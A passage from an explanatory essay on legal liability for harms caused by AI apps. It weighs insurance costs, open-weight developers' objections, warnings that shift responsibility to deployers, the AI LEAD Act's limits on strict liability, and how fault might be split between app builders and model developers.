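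If an app with 50,000 users caused one $100,000 injury a year on average, insurance would cost about $2 per user a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer that couldn't predict the injuries might charge far more, and the maker of a free app couldn't cover the premium by raising its price. But some dangers, like the green tick, cost very little to fix.

Developers of open models object that they can't see what others build with published weights or withdraw a dangerous version, so liability for every resulting app might stop them from publishing at all. Hilbert responds that adequate warnings could shift responsibility to those who deploy and use the model. The AI LEAD Act would similarly limit a developer's strict liability after a deployer made a major unauthorised change. Both rules are fair to the developer, but they could leave an injured person with a claim against someone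 who can't pay, such as a student who built the app.

A small company that builds an app on a licensed model can't examine the model's weights. If a court presumed that the app was defective, the company might have to pay because it couldn't explain someone else's model. It would be fairer to make each company answer for the part it controls, with the app builder explaining the interface and the model developer explaining the model's behaviour. A start-up could ask for the developer's test results before signing a licence, but a large developer with thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate with one of them.
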